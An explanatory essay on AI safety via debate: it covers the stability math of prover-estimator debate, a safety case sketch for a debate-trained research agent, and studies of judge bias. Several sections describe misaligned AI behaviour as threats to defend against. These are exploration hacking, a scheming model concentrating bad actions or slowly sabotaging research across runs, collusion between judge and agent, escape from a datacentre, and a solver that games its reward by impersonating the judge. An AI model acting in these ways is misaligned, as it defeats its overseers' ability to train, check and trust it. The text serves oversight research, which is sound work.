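An argument is ρ-stable at a split if randomly altering the correct answers to the subclaims, in any way that makes each one wrong with probability at most ε, changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

Suppose the conclusion is a majority vote of seven subclaims, and four of them are true. Changing any one of those four reverses the vote. If someone picks one of the four at random and changes it, each answer is wrong with probability at most 1/4, but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 4. If five are true, two have to change to reverse the vote, and ρ is 5/2. If all seven are true, ρ is 7/4. A majority vote of seven is therefore always 4-stable.

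If instead all seven subclaims have to be true, and they are, then changing any one of them reverses the conclusion, and ρ is 7. Like robustness, stability depends on how close the vote is. In a majority vote on 99 subclaims, ρ is just under 4 when 66 are true, and ρ is 50 when only 50 are true.

### Why an honest Alice comes out ahead

Suppose the main claim is true, Alice says so, and Bob gives it a probability of 0. Alice loses the starting reward of 1/256 because of his lie. In round 3 she says his estimate is too low. If his estimates for the subclaims are now accurate, they imply that the main claim is true, and Alice gains 1/64.

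To avoid this, Bob has to give estimates under which the main claim is still false. Because the argument is 4-stable, at least one of them must be off by 1/4 or more. Alice picks the worst one. If Bob is accurate in round 2, she gains at least 1/16 × 1/4 = 1/64. If he keeps lying, at least one of his new estimates is off by 1/16, then by 1/64, and the human judgement in round 0 reveals any remaining error. Whenever he stops lying, Alice gains at least 1/64, four times what she lost at the start. Bob can also correct his estimates gradually, but he still does no better than by being honest.

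The completeness half of the main theorem assumes that for all but a fraction γ of inputs x from μ, Alice can correctly answer every question in the decomposition, and that for all but a fraction γ, her argument is ρ-stable wherever the debate might go. Then on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of inputs, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/256 here, against every possible Bob.

The condition averages over inputs x, but a mistake on any sub-question still counts as a failure on that input. If each input has a tree of 399 sub-questions and errors are independent, a model that gets 99.9% of sub-questions right will fail the condition on about 33% of inputs.

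A single mistake can cause a large loss. Suppose the last split has seven subclaims, six of them true, and a majority vote decides the result. Alice wrongly believes that one of the six is false. Bob gives that subclaim a probability of 1% and is exactly right about the others. His false estimate doesn't change the result of the vote, so he loses nothing by it. Alice compares his estimates with her own answers and finds that only this one differs, so she picks it and says that 1% is too high. The judge finds the subclaim true, and she loses 0.99, about 250 times her total gain from an honest debate.

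This Bob knew about Alice's mistake in advance. The guarantee covers every Bob, including him, and a Bob who trains against the same Alice for long enough may well learn the mistakes she makes every time.

### Why Bob only has to be right on average

Bob needs to do much less for soundness. Suppose Alice's main claim is that seven subclaims are all true, but exactly one is false and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0 and says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 6/7 probability of being true, and every combination drawn from his distribution makes the main claim false, which matches the probability he gave it.

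Alice has to pick an estimate to challenge. If she says that 6/7 is too low, she gains 1/7 of the weight when the subclaim is true and loses 6/7 of it when it is false. The first happens six times as often, so on average she gains nothing. She also gains nothing on average by saying that 6/7 is too high. Bob has therefore beaten the obfuscated argument without finding the flaw, even though the argument was unstable.

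In general, Bob needs probability estimates that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth. A test is any small computation that takes a claim, a set of answers and Bob's estimates, and returns a number between −1 and 1. It may consult Alice. Bob's estimates pass if, for every test, the average output over μ is nearly the same with the true answers as with answers drawn from his distribution.

The proof constructs these estimates using online gradient descent, which corrects a guess step by step as errors are found. Suppose every claim has the form "this function has no bugs", and 80% of the claims are true. Bob starts at 50% for every claim. A test that counts the true answers shows that his estimates are too low, so he moves them towards 80%. Alice may also have noticed that only 60% of the claims about long functions are true. A test that counts true answers about long functions shows that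 error, and Bob lowers his estimates for those. He stops when no test shows a difference of δ or more. He may still give a probability of 60% to the claim that a function has no bugs when it certainly has one, but Alice can't exploit that on average.

The process has to end, because the average difference found over T corrections is at most 3√(2^q/T). If every correction responds to a difference of at least δ, there can be at most 9 · 2^q/δ² corrections, regardless of the size of Alice's network. For a single yes-or-no claim and δ = 0.1, the limit is 1,800.

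Nobody could actually run this process, since finding a difference requires the true answers. It proves only that a suitable Bob exists, as a circuit that replays all the corrections and may consult Alice at every step. With q subclaims there are 2^q combinations of answers. The number of corrections grows with 2^q, each correction updates 2^q probabilities, and writing out the whole distribution adds another factor of 2^q. The bound on Bob's size is therefore proportional to

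q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²

where n is the length of the input and η is the profit that Bob's remaining inaccuracy may leave to Alice. Each additional subclaim makes the bound a little more than eight times as large.

The soundness half of the theorem says that for every Alice, some Bob of this size keeps her average payoff over μ to at most

(fraction of inputs that she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

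If Alice always answers wrongly, she averages at most η. This half does not require her argument to be stable or her subclaims to be answerable.

Bob's opponent, Alice, chooses his questions, but the construction treats her strategy as fixed. In each round, it averages over the subclaims that this particular Alice produces, so Bob is accurate on the distribution he will face, and C is 1. If Alice changes her strategy, the construction needs a new Bob. The old Bob's estimates may also no longer be accurate if users ask questions from a distribution other than μ.

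### The price of 95% correct answers

Because Bob depends on Alice, the result about training uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice, the leader, commits to a strategy and Bob, the follower, responds to it. By the equilibrium theorem, if provability (Alice knowing every answer in the decomposition) and stability each hold on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of inputs, then in every approximate equilibrium Alice correctly answers a fraction greater than 1 − 5ε of inputs.

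For ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 1%, provability and stability may each fail on at most 0.01/256 of inputs, or about 4 in 100,000. The theorem then guarantees that 95% of answers are correct. The requirement is much stricter than the result because Alice earns 1/256 per debate by playing honestly but can lose about 1 when she fails, so failing on one input in 256 would wipe out roughly everything she earned on the rest.

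The 5% consists of 2% for inputs where provability or stability fails, 1% for Bob's inaccuracy, and 2% for training that stops slightly short of equilibrium. With a single split, the 256 would become 16 and each condition could fail on about 6 inputs in 10,000, but the judge would have to settle much harder subclaims.

With seven subclaims per split, provability covers about 400 answers per input. Alice can get only about one answer in ten million wrong if her errors are independent, or 4 in 100,000 if they all fall on the same few inputs. Even on the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models made errors at roughly 500 to 1,000 times the second rate.

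Bob's side is no easier. Here η has to be 0.01/256, and the bound on his size is about 9 × 10¹⁶ times the length of the input, leaving out a constant factor. The tree has only 343 claims at the bottom, so checking all of them would take far less computation. A deeper tree doesn't help with these numbers, because each extra level multiplies the bound by ρ² = 16 and the tree by only 7. The bound can beat an exhaustive check only if ρ² is smaller than q, and the factor 2^(3q) then makes the bound enormous even for a shallow tree. A trained network might play Bob with far less computation than this construction, but the theorem doesn't show that it can.

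### Whether training could get there

Reaching equilibrium also requires precise training. Alice's payoff has to come within 0.01/256, or about 0.00004, of the best she can achieve. If payoffs typically vary by 0.1 between debates, measuring an average that precisely takes around 6.5 million debates, each ending in a human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent that has adapted to her. They point out that a developer can at least check the outcome, because Alice's average payoff stays below a known threshold if training has failed.

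Nobody seems to have trained language models on this exact protocol at scale, but other kinds of debate training provide some evidence. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), accuracy levelled off below what training with verifiable rewards achieved, and the researchers could not explain why. They expect debaters trained with current models and protocols to learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict what they can do. The theorem rules out this problem because it treats human judgement as correct by definition.

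UK AISI lists the accuracy demanded of Alice among its open problems, along with the exponential-time construction of Bob. It also suggests aiming for honesty, which is weaker than correctness. The current theorem guarantees nothing about Alice's answer when a question is too hard for her, but a theorem about honesty might ensure that she gives her best guess.

### Leaving the choice to chance

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems, and it is sound on every input instead of on average. Alice splits the claim and states an answer for every subclaim. If her answers don't support the claim, or if the split has a sensitivity above ρ, she loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the rule and her answers. At the bottom of the recursion, the judge checks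 the one remaining answer.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 papers meet both conditions. If the claim is false, she is wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so picking one of them at random finds a wrong answer more than a quarter of the time. After three such splits, Alice is still defending a false answer with probability at least 1/64. Repeating the debate 293 times catches her at least once with 99% probability. That takes 293 human judgements, compared with 970,299 to check every claim at the bottom of the full tree.

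This Bob doesn't need to know whether any paper is correct, so an ordinary program could play him. Soundness would then no longer depend on a trained opponent, and the questions would come from random choices that a trainer can reproduce, as in a single-prover proof.

The completeness theorem still requires Alice to solve every node of the tree, and an Alice who has to win all 293 debates can't make many mistakes. But a verifier could tolerate some wrong answers in the tree by allowing a few losses. Suppose that on some input an honest Alice gets 0.1% of the sampled answers wrong, and that the votes are clear enough for her other mistakes not to matter. She then loses at most 0.3% of debates, while an Alice defending a false claim loses at least 1.6%. With 2,000 independent debates and a limit of 15 losses, the verifier rejects the honest Alice about once in 2,000 cases and accepts the dishonest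 one at most about once in 1,000.

### Arguments that are lost

Neither protocol covers honest arguments that are too sensitive. If 99 subclaims must all be true, the sensitivity ρ is 99. Li and colleagues prove that this limitation is unavoidable as long as human judgement is a black box. If every split in a tree of d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together need at least 0.98 · ρ^d judgements to be right 99% of the time, counting Bob's predictions of the judge's answers. For three levels of 99 subclaims that must all be true, this is about 951,000 judgements, or 98% of the tree.

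Mathematical proofs usually have this form, since one false step can ruin the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the models write such parts in Lean, where a program can check them, and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in much of science. Real questions often combine both kinds of argument. In an example from UK AISI, a model first spells out what a vague question means and then collects evidence, which won't help if the model has misunderstood the question.

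An unstable argument can sometimes become stable if each subclaim is decided by majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. The protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent, and if it isn't, the protocol becomes less safe as well as less useful. For example, ten studies may seem to support a claim independently, but if they share a faulty dataset, a single error can invalidate them all.

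## A research agent trained by debate: tolerating a known error rate

In the previous section's example, the theorem about prover-estimator debate allowed 5% of Alice's answers to be wrong even when all its conditions held. A developer who can't remove such errors can instead use the model for work where they do limited harm. In their 2025 safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues choose AI research inside an AI company. Their agent is a language model slightly better than people at this research, and they focus on the danger of sabotage, such as a paper with invented results.

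A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a particular job. This one is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong argument along these lines with current techniques.

### The job and the four claims

The company runs two copies of the model. One copy discusses research ideas with the developers but can't run code. The other works in a datacentre with no outside connection. The developers send it a question that would take a person one or two weeks to answer, and it works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours. It then sends back a document like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. The sketch covers only the second copy. The first could try to manipulate or blackmail the developers, so it needs a separate argument.

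The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the model close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain much by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the model is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the company uses the model, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A model with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

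Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so an innocent mistake counts towards ε just as a lie does.

For the first claim, the company can check that rewards have levelled off. But rewards also level off if a debater never tries some of its best moves, because training can reinforce only what the model tries. Avoiding those moves on purpose, to keep its behaviour from changing, is called exploration hacking. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward barely falls, she was probably not holding back. The Go researchers tested KataGo in much the same way, and KataGo failed. The test is weaker in debate if Bob is a copy of the same model and also holds back.

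Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a guarantee against exploration hacking a major gap. A complete guarantee would be very hard to get. For example, if the model knows a long password that the judge could check instantly, random guessing will not produce it, so the developer would need the model to volunteer it. A method that could always get the model to do so would solve much of the alignment problem by itself.

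The second claim compares debate with a hypothetical procedure, M, that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a simulated person judge every path. M would take too much computation to run. The claim holds if debate gives nearly the same answers as M and if those answers are mostly true. A theorem now shows that prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished when the sketch appeared, gives nearly the same answers as M under the demanding conditions described earlier.

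It is less certain that arguments in AI research are stable, and Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence of this blank. A researcher's sense of which idea is promising may come from long experience that nobody can break down into subclaims. Debaters might also defend a false conclusion by changing a word's meaning from one subclaim to the next, and a judge who sees only one subclaim would miss the change.

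*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides some evidence on both claims. In its experiments, a Gemini model learned to solve mathematics problems while a weaker, frozen model judged its answers. Without a critic, the solver learned to impersonate the judge in its solutions, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. Matches between earlier and later versions of the solver and critic suggested that both had stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, with no clear sign that they were cycling through the same strategies.

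Debate training stabilized, but with about a quarter of the answers wrong. Most of those errors probably occurred because the problems are hard, since training on the known answers reached only 77.3% accuracy. The cause makes no difference to the safety case, because the fourth claim has to cover every error.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI lab using oversight protocols of this kind in production.

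### Training that continues during use

A model that debated well in training may do worse on the questions it gets in deployment. To support the third claim, the company holds a debate on every answer and action and retrains the model on the results every k steps, with the same reward as before, so new questions enter the training data soon after they come up. In the terms used earlier, μ changes as the questions change, and C returns to about 1 after each successful retraining.

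*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes the settings in which this is enough. A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause if all later decisions are good. (This ρ is unrelated to the ρ of stability.) Let k be the number of decisions made before the model learns from a given one. The goal is to lose at most about ρk√T relative to an aligned model over T decisions.

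This bound comes from replacing an aligned model's decisions with the real model's, one at a time. Each of the T replacements adds a loss of at most ρ, so the total loss is at most ρT. Training improves on this by adjusting the model in steps. Larger steps make the model overshoot more, which adds a loss proportional to the step size times T. Smaller steps make it adapt more slowly, which adds a loss proportional to 1 divided by the step size. A step size of 1/√T makes both losses proportional to √T.

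This proof requires a convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) loss function. Neural networks don't have one, and Christiano argues only informally that something similar should hold for them, at least compared with the best model that training could find.

Christiano's argument also assumes a perfect training objective. Debate leaves an error rate of ε′ even at equilibrium, so Buhl and colleagues add a second term, ρε′T, to the bound. The table uses ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 5%, and leaves out constants.

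| Decisions T | Total loss with a perfect objective | Average loss per decision | Average with 5% errors at equilibrium |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.051 |

The average falls as T grows, but in the last column it never falls below 0.05. The total keeps rising even with a perfect objective. The bound also doesn't restrict when the losses occur. Over 10,000 decisions, it allows 9,000 perfect ones followed by 1,000 of the worst possible, so a good record does not guarantee that the next decision will be good.

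The bound assumes that one model handles all the questions well and that training can find it. But KataGo's developers repeatedly retrained it against cyclic attacks, and attackers kept finding new ones.

Retraining also corrects only the errors that the debates catch. If the judge accepts a certain kind of false claim, each retraining rewards the model for making such claims. In the Gemini experiment without a critic, more training made the answers worse. A company that never stops training needs the judge to remain reliable for as long as it uses the model.

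### Assuming the worst about every error

The errors that remain after training are the ones debate didn't penalise. Nobody knows which they are or how much harm they could do, and a scheming model might save its harmful actions for those cases. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error has the worst effect the setting allows. The fourth claim holds if sabotage takes at least Z bad actions and the agent can't take that many in one run.

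They propose to support this by calculating the expected number of bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, ε is 1%, and sabotage requires 25 bad actions. The average run then has 10 bad actions. If errors are independent, fewer than one run in 20,000 has 25 or more.

But a scheming model could concentrate its errors, taking 25 bad actions in 40% of its runs and none in the rest, which also averages 10 per run. To limit successful sabotage to one run in 1,000 however the model distributes its bad actions, ε would have to be at most 1 in 40,000. Limiting the expected number of bad actions is therefore not enough, given that Buhl and colleagues otherwise treat the model as an adversary. Retraining might break up such a pattern, but only if the debates reveal the bad actions.

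The assumption requires the datacentre to stay offline, the company to examine everything that leaves it, and the agent to be unable to interfere with the resets or the retraining. The developers also have to decide what counts as one action, which Buhl and colleagues leave open. The values of ε and Z would be very different if an action were a single command rather than a whole experiment.

Resets stop one run from leaving messages for the next, but every run uses the same model. If that model slightly understates the results of one safety method, it can do so in 50 papers without any communication between runs. Each paper might be harmless alone, but together they could lead the company to abandon the method. Buhl and colleagues mention that their argument could fail because of slow sabotage or coordination between copies that never communicate. They work out the argument in detail only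 for research sabotage, and leave malicious code and escape from the datacentre to similar arguments.

### Passing n debates

The company gives a finished paper an extra check, which also makes sabotage harder. It trains a "checker" version of the model on questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. It then holds n debates about the paper and uses the paper only if it passes all of them.

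Suppose a false paper has probability p of passing one debate. If the debates err independently, it passes all n debates with probability pⁿ. If the checker or the judge is wrong about that paper every time, more debates make no difference. The table compares three cases in which about 10% of false papers pass a single debate. In the mixed case, 1% of false papers have a flaw that no debate will expose, and the others have an independent 10% chance of passing each debate. The last column is for true papers that have an independent 95% chance of passing each debate.

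| Debates | False papers accepted, independent errors | False papers accepted, fixed errors | False papers accepted, mixed errors | True papers accepted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10.9% | 95% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 2.0% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% | 1.1% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10% | 1.0% | 77% |

In the mixed case, the third debate helps somewhat and the fifth hardly at all, while the company loses more true papers with each one. Even the 1% figure holds only if flaws occur at random, because an agent that knows which flaws always pass can put one in any paper it wants to corrupt.

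Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what happens when several judges agree. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each was wrong on roughly a third of 1,000 items. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If the errors had been independent, it would have been wrong about 0.01% of the time. (The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors are debatable.)

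The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, nine such judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges cannot raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.56 among frontier models, which made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The best of the combinations it tested included both frontier and open-weight models.

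These studies combined different models, whereas the proposed check repeats debates with one checker, so its errors may be even more alike. But the debaters can raise different points each time, which a plain vote doesn't allow. A company could test whether repeating debates helps by planting flaws in papers and comparing how many survive one debate with how many survive five. The test would cover only the kinds of flaw people think to plant.

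A paper can also mislead without containing a false claim, for example by reporting only the experiments that favour one conclusion. Buhl and colleagues accept that questions about untrue claims might not catch this, but hope that the debates on individual actions will catch some of it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a similar problem about the debate itself, where a debater can establish a true claim while framing the evidence to influence the judge's later decisions.

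### Errors that the judge makes every time

People couldn't judge a debate about every action the agent takes, so the sketch uses a judge model that imitates human judges. Both the human judges and the judge model need to be free of large systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing people in subjects such as mathematics, where the right answers are known, but good results there might not carry over to research questions. The judge model could also misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Buhl and colleagues would try to show that it isn't capable of this, but they are unsure whether that would work for a sufficiently strong judge model.

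People make partly predictable errors when they judge debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates between language models about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain fallacies or anchor the reader on an early impression. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not that side was right. The effect was significant for the four methods together but not for any one of them.

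Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so the figure doesn't describe debates in general. But training would select arguments in a similar way, by rewarding whatever sways the judge.

A model may also respond to a debate differently from a person. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used debates about little-known scientific and technical developments. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The models had probably seen many of the facts in training, so they had less to learn from the debates than people did. Still, a model that becomes less accurate after reading a debate would be a poor substitute for human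 judges, who become more accurate.

Carro and colleagues note that their debaters argued for assigned statements, so the results concern average cases and not the claims an adversary would pick. A trained debater can choose what the judge has to decide. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes the questions people normally answer from those that trained debaters lead them to. A judge who is rarely wrong on the first kind may be wrong on all of the second, like a model with fixed errors. The developer can sample the second kind by running the debaters, but somebody still has to find the right answers.

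Irving proposes a debate rule for cases where people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of some known distribution of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob commits to a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the distribution. Whenever the debate reaches a question in that set, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would still succeed no matter which such set of questions the judge got wrong.

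Bob couldn't write down a rule covering every possible question, so a saved copy of him would apply the rule. The verifier resets the copy after each question, as in the rewinding protocol, and tests it on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai argues that this could defeat many honest arguments. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular program ever stops, and the judge can answer such questions about any program. The questions that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can reject every one of them. Wei Dai also asks how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. Irving replies that larger teams with more time could sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Otherwise, the developer could raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little, which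 Irving admits isn't ideal. The resulting ε may be too low to be safe.

Another response, *can we trust the judge*, suggests building known human biases into the adversarial training and modelling judges with signal detection theory. This theory treats a judge's ability to distinguish true claims from false ones separately from the judge's general readiness to say "true". A developer could correct for a judge who says "true" too readily, but not for one who can't tell the difference.

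In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Buhl, Irving, Voudouris and others describe supervising AI agents as a formidable challenge because of the speed, scale and opacity of the agents' actions.

### When one error is enough

In a high-stakes setting, the third and fourth claims fail. Retraining can't undo a disaster, and a single bad action may be enough to cause one. To have a 99% chance of taking no bad action in a million independent actions, the agent would need an error rate of about one in 100 million.

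Buhl and colleagues have two main ideas for such settings but are far from confident in either. The first is to debate candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. The model could then learn from a bad candidate without causing harm, and the company could reduce the risk further by generating many candidates. But if the company chooses the candidate that does best in debate, a larger pool is more likely to contain one that fools the judge.

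The second is to reuse whatever methods eventually solve exploration hacking. These might include ways to find the situations in which a model would behave badly, so that the developer could train the model on them in advance. Buhl and colleagues also think it plausible that people miss serious errors less often than trivial ones, and that the remaining errors would therefore do little damage. That might be true of honest mistakes, but a scheming model would look for serious errors that people miss.

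They see a more immediate use for the low-stakes argument. Early systems, working under careful restrictions, could do the alignment research needed for later, more dangerous ones. The setting is low-stakes only if the company doesn't rely too heavily on any one paper. If a false paper led the company to release a dangerous system, that would be a high-stakes error, even if the agent that wrote the paper never left the datacentre.
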